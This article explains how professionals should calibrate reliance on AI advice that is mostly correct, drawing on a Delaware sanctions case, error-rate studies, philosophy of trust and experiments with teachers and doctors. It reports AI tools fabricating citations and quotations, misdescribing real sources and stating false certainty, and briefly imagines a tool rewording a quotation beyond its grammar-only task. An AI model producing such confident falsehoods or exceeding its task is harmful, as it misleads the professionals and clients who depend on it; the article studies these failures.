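# Trust calibration: when professionals should rely on AI advice that is mostly correct

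## What a mostly correct answer is

Trust calibration means relying on an adviser as much as the adviser's reliability warrants. Lawyers, doctors and financial advisers now face this problem with artificial intelligence (AI) systems, whose answers are usually right but sometimes wrong in one detail that matters. An *almost-right error* is a mistake of this kind. The rest of the answer is correct and well formed, so its appearance doesn't reveal the mistake. In 2026 a Delaware judge dealt with several such errors that remained after an attempt to correct them.

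The case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, is a dispute over the advance payment of legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes. The plaintiffs' counsel came from a firm that Steptoe, another law firm, ranks among the state's most prominent. On 22 January, counsel filed a brief revised with a generative AI tool. Five days later the other side told the court that the brief contained citations to decisions that do not exist, made-up quotations, and statements of law that the cited cases did not support. Counsel filed a corrected brief the next day.

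In a 1 July order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) found that counsel had removed the quotation marks from the false statements but kept the statements. The corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real decision from 2002, for the principle that fiduciaries (people who manage something on others' behalf) almost always have a financial stake aligned with the entities they serve. *Perconti* concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit and does not state that principle. Counsel assured the court that the authorities "are real" and supported the argument. *Perconti* is real but does not support the argument, and anyone who checked only that the case exists would have found nothing wrong. The plaintiffs also won on the merits, as Delaware Litigation, a practitioner's blog, points out, so their brief misstated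 the law while arguing for the winning result.

Will's sanctions opinion followed on 13 November. It ordered the lawyer who signed the brief to pay the court $2,500 for failing to verify it but did not penalize the firm, according to the Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*, an entry in a register of AI incidents. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that this lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, was leading a pilot of the AI search tool Perplexity Enterprise, and had left the citation checking to a junior attorney and a paralegal. So neither unfamiliarity with AI nor the lack of a checking step explains what happened.

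### How a language model produces an answer

Tools of this kind run on a large language model, a program that calculates how likely each word or part of a word is to come next in a text. The program picks one of the likely options, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Developers first train it to make these predictions on an enormous body of writing, then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers.

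No step in this loop checks whether a sentence is true. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introduction to the field, attributes false answers mainly to training that rewards plausible continuations, because the most probable continuation still sounds fluent and confident when the model lacks the answer. Mistakes in the training text and side effects of later training add to the problem. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), written with banks in mind, concludes that a firm can manage such errors but cannot eliminate them.

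The result is usually called *hallucination*, meaning content that is false or has no basis in the model's sources but is stated as fact. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) treats incorrectness and plausibility as the two central dimensions, and separates wrong answers that become correct when the user rephrases the question from those that recur in every phrasing. Asking again in different words may expose the first kind of error, but the second kind will produce the same wrong answer both times, which a hurried reader may mistake for confirmation.

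Hallucinations and almost-right errors only partly overlap. A completely invented answer is a hallucination but is not almost right. A clinical note that leaves out an allergy can be an almost-right error even if every sentence in it is true.

Many professional tools use *retrieval-augmented generation*. The system first searches a collection of documents, such as case law or company filings, and inserts the passages it finds into the model's input, usually out of the user's sight. The model then writes an answer that cites them. The answer can therefore draw on material that was not in the model's training data, and the reader can open the cited documents. The model still generates its answer fragment by fragment, however, so it can misdescribe a document even when the text is in its input. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that retrieval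 has improved accuracy without bringing it to 100%, and the error rates of legal research tools, given in a later section, support this.

*Human review*, also called keeping a human in the loop, is a step in which a person must examine an AI output before it takes effect. Examples include a doctor signing an AI-drafted note and an analyst approving a memo. In Delaware, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal contentions have a basis in existing law. Will held that the lawyer cannot delegate this duty to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program.

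### Two senses of "mostly correct"

"Mostly correct" can describe a system that gets most of its answers right, or a single answer that is right in most of its parts. People mix up the two meanings, and the accuracy figures for each can differ widely.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) audited 980 first answers, from 14 models to 70 factual questions, and found about 96% of them correct. But professional work, such as a research memo or a treatment plan, usually contains dozens of claims, and the reader needs all the important ones to be correct.

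Suppose an answer makes thirty claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being true. The chance that all thirty are true is 0.98^30, or about 55%, so almost half of such answers would contain at least one error. At 99% per claim, the chance that all thirty are true rises to 74%, and at 96%, the figure for the short factual questions, it falls to 29%. In general, if each of *n* independent claims is wrong with probability *p*, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

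Errors may cluster in certain documents because the subject is obscure or because one misreading gets repeated. When this happens, the average number of errors stays the same, but fewer answers contain errors and those that do contain more of them. In the earlier example of thirty claims at 98% accuracy, an answer contains 0.6 errors on average. If the errors are independent, about 45% of answers contain at least one. At the opposite extreme, where errors occur only in blocks of thirty, 2% of answers are entirely wrong and the other 98% have no errors.

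*LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) provides data on where actual documents fall between these extremes. Four AI agents wrote 1,440 memos on 30 public companies, each from a fixed set of official filings. An automated checker then compared 77,272 claims with the same filings and labelled a claim "refuted" only where the filings directly contradicted it. In the table, the column for independent errors applies the formula above to each agent's average number of claims; the other figures come from the paper.

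| Agent (model) | Claims per memo | Claims refuted | Memos with a refuted claim, if errors were independent | Memos with a refuted claim, observed | Refuted claims per flawed memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 63.2 | 1.77% | 68% | 37% | 3.02 |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 49.8 | 1.28% | 47% | 41% | 1.57 |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 48.4 | 1.17% | 43% | 40% | 1.41 |
| Qwen (qwen3.8-flash) | 53.3 | 1.19% | 47% | 41% | 1.54 |

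The calculation that assumes independent errors comes fairly close for three of the agents, but not for Codex. Codex had the highest rate of false claims but the lowest share of flawed memos, because its errors were clustered. Of its 360 memos, 25 contained six or more errors, and no other agent had more than one such memo. One Codex memo on the retailer Home Depot gave comparable sales growth as "not disclosed" in three sections, although the earnings release reports an increase of 0.8%.

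The refuted share may overstate or understate the true error rate. People who reviewed 200 refuted claims agreed with the checker on 94% of them, so a few claims were wrongly counted as errors. Between 5% and 11% of claims could not be settled with the evidence in the bundle, and the study did not count these as wrong.

*AgenticFinBench* (2026), a second financial study, gives similar results with a looser definition, counting claims that are false or that the checker could not confirm. Such claims made up about 4% of all claims in answers by the model Kimi K3, regardless of answer length. But the share of answers containing at least one rose from 43% in the quarter of answers with the fewest claims to 81% in the quarter with the most. The unconfirmed claims were also heavily concentrated in a few questions, with the worst tenth of questions containing between 38% and 93% of them across 18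 configurations.

Bunching helps a reviewer only if the bad answers can be recognised in advance. Subject matter is one clue. *IUQ* (2026), a study of long answers, found that models were less reliable on a question set made up mainly of biographies of lesser-known people than on one about popular topics, and more likely to mix true claims with invented ones. Bunching also makes a spot check more informative, because one false figure is then a reason to recheck every line, which it would not be if errors were independent.

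### Kinds of almost-right error

What a reviewer has to check depends on the type of error. In *Perconti*, the source was real but the description of it was false. Will had seen the same error a year earlier in *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock* (2025), where a motion cited *Deutsch v. ZST Digital Networks* for the idea that a party may not unilaterally halt the exchange of evidence. *Deutsch* was about a request for an arrest warrant. Confirming that a case exists won't catch this kind of error, so a reviewer has to read it.

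A rule can also be real, accurately described and out of date. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) examined texts, including EU laws, whose publishers had later issued corrections. It tested five models on 59 questions whose answers the corrections had changed, without supplying the documents. Most of the 295 answers gave neither version, and the model stated that it did not know in only one of them. Of the 127 answers that gave one version, 45% gave the uncorrected text. In finance, a hypothetical example is a pension plan that uses last year's contribution limit. These errors are hard to catch because the old figure was once right, so a quick search may turn up a reputable document that contains it.

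Medical guidelines go out of date in the same way. The European Society of Cardiology revises its guidelines every few years. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about four of them from memory. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, compared the claims in the answers with the guideline text and flagged 606 instances as contradicted. A manual audit attributed 37 of these to a mismatch between guideline versions.

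Sometimes an answer states the current rule correctly but applies it to the wrong facts. For example, a legal memo might say accurately that a claim for breach of contract lapses six years after the breach, then count the six years from the day the parties signed, although the breach came three years later. In *AI and the problem of plausible answers*, the lawyer Neal Fialkow (2026) argues that such errors are built into the way people use AI systems. Users leave out facts, such as how long a symptom has lasted, so the model has to make assumptions to answer, and it does not reliably list them. Each step then follows from the one before, so a reviewer who tests only the logic will approve the answer. Fialkow gives no measurements, but the mechanism is easy to reproduce with any question that leaves out a date.

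Omissions are hard to catch because there is no sentence to check. Axios describes a Yale School of Medicine study in which first-year students revised their own clinical notes with AI-generated drafts. The AI notes often omitted important details, including how long the patient had had the symptoms. Only a reader who knows what a full note contains, or who saw the patient, is likely to notice. Falsely stating that information is unavailable is similar to omitting it and may be worse, because an analyst who believes the statement has no reason to look for the information. Of the 402 refuted claims in the Codex memos, 132 were that a company had not disclosed a figure when it had.

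Another type of error is a wrong number in a sound method, which is the main type in finance. In the study by Luo and colleagues, incorrect values made up 61% to 88% of each agent's refuted claims, and for every agent except Codex, most of the rest were miscalculated growth rates. An investment practitioner who read individual memos closely found growth figures with the wrong sign, figures taken from the neighbouring row of a table, and operating cash flow used in place of free cash flow. In each case the structure of the analysis was right, and only someone checking the memo against the filing would have seen the mistake.

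An answer can also be wrong only in its confidence. European cardiology guidelines recommend Class I treatments, while Class IIa treatments are ones the doctor should consider. Masimov and colleagues found one answer that presented a Class IIa recommendation as Class I. The treatment was in the guideline, but a doctor could not see from the answer that the guideline leaves room for judgement. False certainty does not fade as models learn more facts. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model at its release on AA-Omniscience, a test that rewards factual recall and penalises wrong answers, but it still hallucinated often.

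None of these kinds is inherently more dangerous than the others, because the size of an error doesn't determine how much harm it does. In a hypothetical case, a child who weighs 20 kg needs morphine by injection at 0.1 mg per kilogram, or 2.0 mg. The AI answer has the right drug, weight, route and interval, but omits the decimal point and gives the dose as 20 mg. Because of that one-character error, the child would receive ten times the intended dose and could stop breathing. If the answer had instead given the right dose but cited the wrong textbook, authors and year for the dosing rule, it would have contained three errors and probably hurt nobody.

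Error rates are a poor guide to risk unless someone also assesses how serious the errors are. Luo and colleagues state that their count of flawed memos is meant to prompt checking and does not measure how serious the flaws are. Most of the percentages in this field do not measure seriousness either.

### Whether errors are becoming rarer and harder to see

AI systems are making fewer errors per claim. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), the best chatbots answered about 95% of questions about the day's news correctly, up from roughly 60% for the best retrieval systems on a comparable test in 2022. The Verge (2026) reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its GPT-5.3 predecessor on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance.

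Progress is less steady when measured by whole answers. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart for the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, shows the share of answers with a major false claim falling from 20.6% for GPT-4o to 4.8% for GPT-5 in its thinking mode. The gain from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, in April 2026, was much smaller. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5*, the newer model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often. The newsletter writer Karo Zieminski says this is because the newer model includes more facts in each answer.

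The formula for independent claims shows how this can happen. The chance of at least one error is 45% both for thirty claims with a 2% error rate and for forty claims with a 1.5% error rate. A user who reads whole documents would notice no improvement, although the model's error rate per claim had fallen by a quarter.

The case that errors are getting harder to see is more indirect. None of these studies compared how many mistakes readers caught in the output of older and newer models, so the case rests on the kind of error that remains. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models programming requests that nobody could fulfil, some because the task is impossible in theory and some because they named software that does not exist. In 43% of the hallucinations, the code used only real components and ran without trouble, but a comment or the surrounding explanation described it as doing something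 it cannot do. As in *Perconti*, everything these answers name is real, so checking the names against a list of real things would not reveal the error. The shares of different kinds of hallucination depended heavily on the type of request, so the 43% figure will not carry over to ordinary work.

Automatic checking probably has the same effect, because it removes the crude errors first. When Masimov and colleagues let their system rewrite the claims that its checker had rejected, genuine errors in the final answers fell to 1.7%. Based on an expert's blind review of 100 accepted claims, they estimate that about 3% of the claims the checker accepted were wrong. The five missed errors they describe were small departures from the guideline, such as a heart rate of 175 beats per minute instead of 170, and none was a fabrication. Five is a small sample, but it suggests that a doctor reading a checked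 answer will find fewer mistakes, and that the remaining ones are those that look most like the truth.

A related difficulty is that the reader cannot tell whether an answer on an obscure subject contains an error. In *LLMPEDIA* (2026), an encyclopedia that language models wrote from memory, the share of claims that checkers could confirm fell from 94% to 56% as the subjects became more obscure. The share they could show to be false stayed below 2%. Almost all of the drop came from claims that no available outside source could confirm or refute.

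## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust* is an attitude that makes a person willing to depend on an adviser under uncertainty. John Lee and Katrina See defined trust in automation in similar terms in 2004. *Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on the adviser's answer. *Trustworthiness* consists of the qualities that would make it reasonable to depend on the adviser. In everyday speech, people use "trust" for all three, but any of them can occur without the others.

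Suppose a hospital requires a brain scan whenever an AI tool flags a possible stroke. A doctor who thinks the tool raises too many false alarms orders the scan anyway, so she relies on the tool without trusting it. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, a philosophy paper, describes a similar case in which a climber doubts her partner's grip but takes his hand because there is nothing else to hold.

A doctor at another hospital has read the trials of the same tool and would gladly use it, but his hospital forbids it, so he trusts the tool without relying on it. Suppose a small company builds a tool that misses fewer strokes than any competitor, and nobody outside the company has tested it. The tool is trustworthy, but a doctor outside the company has no good reason to believe so and would be right not to rely on it.

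A survey question about trust therefore measures something different from a log of accepted suggestions, and neither measures the tool's accuracy.

### What trust requires

Philosophers have mostly asked what trust adds to reliance. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier answered that it adds dependence on another person's good will. Her best-known example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were relying on his habits and not on his good will towards them. Similarly, after someone has poisoned food in the local shop, people may keep buying there because they rely on new security guards to deter poisoners, even though they no longer trust the people around them.

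Baier also treats trust as a three-part relation, in which one person trusts another with something she values and gives the other some discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has gone beyond what the parents entrusted to him, even if he meant well. An AI tool can also go beyond its task. A lawyer might ask one to correct the grammar in a brief and find that it has also reworded a quotation.

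Many later philosophers took Baier to mean that every breach of trust is a betrayal. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that she wrote "betrayed, or at least let down", and gives examples of the milder failure. A goalkeeper who trusts a defender to cover the near post feels let down, but not betrayed, when the defender doesn't. An editor is annoyed when an author misses a deadline, but may feel betrayed if the author sends the promised paper to a rival journal, because that arrangement called for loyalty. The paper says that a breach of trust in experts need not be a betrayal, which makes trust of this kind the closer model for professional advice.

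Management researchers needed a definition of trust they could apply to colleagues and firms. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined it as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, expecting that party to do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. By this definition, a lawyer who intends to read every case an AI tool cites does not need to trust its citations.

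Their model lists three qualities that make someone seem trustworthy. *Ability* is skill in the relevant area, *benevolence* is concern for the truster's interests, and *integrity* is adherence to principles the truster accepts. A financial adviser may have ability and still steer clients towards the funds that pay him the highest commission. Test results can establish an AI tool's ability, but benevolence and integrity are easier to look for in the company that sells it.

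Mayer and colleagues separate trust from predictability. A boss who always punishes employees for bringing bad news is predictable, but that does not make them more willing to bring it. Predictability can still help people rely on a tool appropriately. A doctor who knows that a note-writing tool always leaves out allergies can use it safely by adding them herself.

Katherine Hawley rejects the idea that trust depends on motives, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. In her view, to trust someone to do something is to believe that she has a commitment to do it and to rely on her to meet it. Suppose a colleague regularly brings too much lunch because he misjudges quantities, and you count on eating what is left. You rely on him, but you don't trust him to feed you, because he has made no commitment to do so. Distrust also presupposes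 a commitment, but one that the person seems unlikely to meet. *Political Trust Commitment and Responsiveness* (2019) applies a similar idea to public officials, and treats trust in them as a judgement about what they have committed to and whether they fulfil it.

Hawley's account makes reliance part of trust, so it has trouble with the doctor who does not rely on the tool because his hospital forbids it. *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* raises other objections to the account and proposes a repair.

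C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022) does not require the trusted thing to be a person. In Nguyen's view, to trust something is to stop asking whether it will do its job. A climber trusts her rope in this sense, and could hardly climb if she reconsidered its strength at every move. The attitude saves effort that people with limited time cannot spare, but it is risky when the thing they trust is usually but not always right.

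### The argument that nobody can trust AI

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. His target is the European Commission's expert group on AI, whose 2019 guidelines asked for trustworthiness in the technology itself as well as in the people and organisations behind it. Ryan accepts that people can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to its actions. His case that this falls short of trust has three premises and a conclusion:

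1. Trust requires more than a prediction. The trusted party must act from good will towards the truster, or from a commitment for which it is responsible, so that its failure could be a betrayal.
2. AI has no feelings and so cannot act from good will.
3. AI cannot bear moral responsibility and so cannot have the right kind of commitment.
4. People can therefore only rely on AI, and "trustworthy AI" should become "reliable AI".

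To support the first premise, Ryan borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The staff can predict his behaviour and rely on it, but it would be odd to say that they trust him. Ryan also uses the philosopher Onora O'Neill's argument that competent people with the same evidence should agree on how reliable something is, but may still differ over whether to trust it. Trust can be greater or less than the record supports, as when people sign peace treaties with those who have broken their word before.

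These examples show that some trust depends on motives, but not that all trust does. The goalkeeper can trust the defender without any prospect of betrayal. Hawley's account doesn't require good will, although it does require that the trusted party can make a commitment. Nguyen's account requires neither, so anyone who accepts it can reject Ryan's conclusion while agreeing with everything he says about machines.

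The second premise is harder to dispute, though Ryan defends it only for narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks. Today's language models handle a much wider range of work, but that doesn't give them feelings. Someone who thinks good will requires being moved by another person's dependence will probably still accept the premise. But good will might instead mean a stable tendency to favour the user's interests, which developers can try to train into a model and testers can look for.

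Ryan's argument has the most practical force in its third premise, which concerns responsibility. The philosopher Andreas Matthias holds that it's unfair to blame designers for the behaviour of a learning machine they don't fully control. Ryan replies that a carmaker could then escape responsibility for a crash by pointing to the car's autonomy. Courts have not accepted that kind of excuse from professionals. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, the Delaware case, the lawyer who signed the brief had to pay, even though an AI tool had helped to write it. Still, nobody can blame a tool, and that rules out trusting it only if trust always requires someone to blame, which is the disputed first premise.

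Ryan considers several replies, including Mark Coeckelbergh's suggestion that "quasi-trust" is enough because an AI system can appear to its user as something like another person. Ryan calls this misplaced trust and says it hides the responsibility of the companies involved. The definition by Mayer and colleagues allows for Coeckelbergh's point, since it applies to a party whom the truster *perceives* as acting with a will of its own. A user who sees a chatbot that way can hold an attitude of trust toward it even if the perception is wrong.

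Another reply, from Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani, is that people trust whole networks of staff, companies and software, such as the online auction site eBay. Such trust is habitual and involves little conscious thought. Ryan answers that eBay's customers trust the company and merely rely on its website. In one of Buechner and Tavani's own examples, a passenger who gets poor service on a flight may resent the airline rather than any particular member of its staff. Ryan takes this to show that the passenger trusted the organisation and not each of its parts.

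Ryan's answer is a sensible reading of much ordinary talk about trust. A doctor who says she trusts a diagnostic tool may mean she trusts the hospital that approved it or the company that maintains it, and both can make commitments to her. That trust does not automatically extend to the tool's answers, because an honest company can sell a tool that makes mistakes.

The habit of not checking is a more serious problem for Ryan's view, because people can have it without believing anything about the tool's motives. A lawyer who no longer opens the cited cases has an attitude towards the tool that will affect her next brief, whether or not philosophers call it trust. Ryan is right that nobody can hold a language model to a promise, but that doesn't mean that the attitude is absent or that organisations needn't study it.

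### What evidence a professional has

Even someone who prefers to speak only of reliance needs grounds for it. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice who knows too little to judge a question directly can choose between two experts who disagree about it. He proposed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals such as credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

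Unlike Goldman's novice, a professional can judge advice in her own field. A tax lawyer, for example, can judge an answer about tax law if she has time to look up the sources. But she usually does not know where the model tends to fail, and she may be a novice in neighbouring areas of law.

Arguments help a professional least when she can't check the premises. Goldman thought a novice might still learn something from how well an expert debates, for example by seeing the expert answer every objection quickly. A language model can answer objections quickly and fluently whether or not it is right, so its performance is poor evidence of accuracy. A second model's agreement may also be weak evidence, because two models trained on much the same text can repeat the same mistake. Goldman gave a similar warning that a guru's followers add little support if they would repeat whatever the guru said.

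Test scores and regulatory approval serve as an AI system's credentials, as long as the tests resemble the professional's own tasks. Results from independent testers are preferable because the company selling the system has a commercial interest in a good score.

Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence for judging experts. Someone who knows no astronomy can still see whether a predicted eclipse occurs. Some professional work offers similar feedback. A urine culture, for example, shows within a few days whether a patient had a bacterial infection. But a legal memo that never reaches a court may get no feedback.

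Errors that are almost right distort a tool's track record, because the user counts each one she misses as a success. If a tool gives 100 answers, 10 of them contain errors and the user notices 4, the tool appears 96% accurate to her when it is actually 90% accurate. In general, the error rate she sees is the true rate multiplied by the share of errors she catches. After long experience with a tool, a careless user can therefore be more confident in it than a careful one.

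### What happens when only the label changes

Two experiments from 2026 tested how professionals respond to AI advice by keeping the advice the same and changing its stated source. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a wrong grade of 5 out of 10, labelled as coming from either a human colleague or an AI system. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the teachers could easily work out the fair grade. The fair grade was 8 for some teachers, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, which made the 5 too lenient.

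The researchers did not use an AI model to produce the grades, so the result concerns the human reader, but they did check that ChatGPT-4o made similar errors. They measured how far each teacher's grade was from the fair grade. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off.

When the grade was too harsh, teachers ended up 1.38 points off on average if they thought a colleague had given it, and 1.58 points off if they thought it came from AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the gap was 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the average error when they thought a colleague had given the grade. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference, but that estimate was much less precise, and its confidence interval included an effect larger than 0.30 points. An analysis of all the teachers together did,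 however, find a significant difference between the harsh and lenient cases.

The teachers rated the AI grader less favourably than the human one, and their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*: "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant; if anything, it went the other way."

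Attitudes still mattered within the study, where teachers who thought the grader more able tended to correct it less. Goulas and colleagues attribute about 73% of the label's effect on harsh grades to perceived ability. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou explains that people read strictness as competence. This explanation is doubtful because it requires the AI label to raise teachers' opinion of the grader's ability. Goulas and colleagues also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the human in both cases, though by a smaller margin when the grade was harsh. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying their choice.

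Danish doctors responded to an AI label in the opposite way. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, asked 372 primary care doctors to assess six hypothetical patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. The doctors estimated each patient's probability of infection and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics, then did both again after seeing a positive or negative result. Half the experiment presented the result as a dipstick test, which doctors use routinely, and the other half as a prediction from a hypothetical AI tool. The doctors were to assume that this tool, a statistical classifier rather than a language model, had clinical approval.

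Both versions had a stated sensitivity of 80% (the share of infections detected) and a stated specificity of 60% (the share of uninfected patients correctly cleared). A positive result is therefore twice as likely in an infected patient as in an uninfected one (0.80 / 0.40), and a negative result is one third as likely (0.20 / 0.60). By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, a doctor who puts the chance of infection at 50% should raise it to about 67% after a positive result and lower it to 25% after a negative one, whichever label the result carries.

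The doctors moved their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result, and by 7.6 points (41%) less after an AI result. Much of the difference came from doctors who hardly responded to the AI. In the AI group, 34.1% changed their estimate by less than three points for most patients, compared with 6.7% in the dipstick group. The rest of the AI group responded to positive results about as strongly as the dipstick group did, but gave too little weight to negative ones. Doctors were also 15 percentage points less likely to stop prescribing antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick result.

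Attitude and behaviour matched better in Denmark than in Greece. Doctors who said they were sceptical of the tool, or complained that they couldn't see how it worked, were more likely to ignore it. One wrote, "I don't trust AI yet". They gave these reasons after seeing the patients, so this evidence has the same weakness as the teachers' ratings. None of the doctors mentioned legal liability, possibly because malpractice suits are practically absent in Denmark.

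The split among the doctors is also relevant to Ryan's argument. They all had the same figures for the tool's accuracy, but a third of them disregarded its results while most of the others used them. By O'Neill's test, that looks more like a difference in trust than a shared judgement of reliability. Alternatively, the sceptics may not have believed the figures.

Another part of the experiment tested the problem of agreement that Goldman raised. The doctors saw an AI result and a dipstick result that always matched. Huang and colleagues told some of them that the AI tool had already used the dipstick result, and told others that the two were independent. Agreement between independent results is stronger evidence, but both groups changed their estimates by about the same amount. In comparable low-risk cases, doctors prescribed antibiotics almost twice as often when they also saw a positive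 dipstick result, even though the AI had already taken it into account.

The Greek and Danish studies differed in more than profession, so their opposite effects do not show that teachers defer to AI and doctors resist it. The teachers compared AI with a colleague, had no information about its accuracy and could work out the right answer from a checklist. The doctors compared it with a test they had used for years, and had no way to find the right answer before deciding. A survey of attitudes would have roughly predicted which doctors would ignore the tool, but it would have led a Greek school to wrongly expect its teachers to correct the AI's harsh grades more often than a colleague's.

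## Calibrated reliance and how it is measured

*Calibrated reliance* means relying on advice when it is likely to be right and resisting it when it is likely to be wrong. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance on a machine *misuse* and neglect of a useful one *disuse*. The Delaware lawyer who signed a brief without verifying it misused an AI tool in this sense, while the Danish doctors who barely responded to their AI test results showed disuse.

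Parasuraman and Riley write that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that they often occur because designers overlook how rare the problem is. Suppose a program that checks legal citations flags 95% of the false ones and 5% of the sound ones. If one citation in 100 is false, a set of 10,000 contains 100 false citations, and the program flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 sound ones, so only 16% of its warnings are correct. A lawyer who sees this many false alarms may start to ignore the warnings and so miss the real errors.

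Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), describe three ways trust can match or fail to match a machine's capability. *Calibration* is the match between the overall level of trust and the machine's overall capability. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted their navigation system too much, and when it malfunctioned, the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. *Resolution* is the degree to which trust rises and falls with capability. A doctor has poor resolution if she trusts a tool about equally on common and rare diseases when it is much worse on the rare ones. *Specificity* means matching trust to the particular function and moment. A lawyer might trust a tool to summarise a contract but not to calculate its deadlines, and might trust it less after a change in the law.

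Researchers can look for the same three properties in behaviour, which questionnaires only partly predict. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI system explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53% of the automation's failures, compared with 19% for low scorers.

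### Why the right average is not enough

Suppose a tool gives 1,000 answers, of which 950 are right, and a reader accepts 95% of them but cannot tell which are wrong. Her acceptance rate matches the tool's accuracy, yet she still accepts about 47 of the 50 wrong answers and rejects about 47 right ones. If she had accepted everything, she would have accepted about three more wrong answers and rejected no right ones. Matching her overall trust to the tool's accuracy is of little use unless she has some way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

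Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) extend this argument in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* to errors that follow no pattern a person could recognise. When an AI makes only such errors, and accuracy is all that matters, people should always follow it if it is more accurate overall than they are, and never if it is less accurate. Judging case by case helps only if people can identify some of the errors. Almost-right errors fall in between, because people can often identify them, but only by opening the source.

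People often judge badly whether to rely on AI advice in a particular case. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) overrode wrong AI advice only 40% of the time, and 38% when the advice came with an explanation. The difference was not statistically significant.

### Two rates for two kinds of mistake

The simplest way to measure reliance is to count how often people's final answers are correct after correct advice and after incorrect advice. Ten of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) took roughly this approach. Schemmer and colleagues object that it cannot separate reliance from coincidence. If a doctor would have made the same wrong diagnosis alone, the AI did not lead the doctor away from a right answer. Schemmer and colleagues also see an ethical difference between an AI that causes a mistake and one that fails to prevent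 it.

Their method therefore has three steps. The person answers alone, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. Cases in which the person and the AI were both right or both wrong at the start are left out, which leaves two rates:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the number of cases in which a wrong human switches to the AI's right answer, divided by all cases with a wrong human and a right AI.
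- **Relative self-reliance** is the number of cases in which a right human holds firm against the AI's wrong answer, divided by all cases with a right human and a wrong AI.

Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance. Someone who never follows it scores the reverse, and a perfect judge scores 100% on both. When Schemmer and colleagues asked people recruited online to spot fake hotel reviews, those who received advice without explanations scored 30% for AI reliance and 72% for self-reliance, so they mostly kept their own answers. The researchers chose reviews on which the AI was wrong half the time, which gave them plenty of bad advice to study, but no professional would keep using an adviser that was wrong that often.

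Reporting both rates is useful because a design change can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised AI reliance and lowered self-reliance. *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* found the opposite when explanations came with confidence scores.

### A test with 46 doctors

Most of this research tests laypeople, who were the participants in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 46 doctors working in dermatology, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after their specialist training. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions.

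The doctor first answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a retrieval-augmented system, along with the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. The doctor rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed the original answer.

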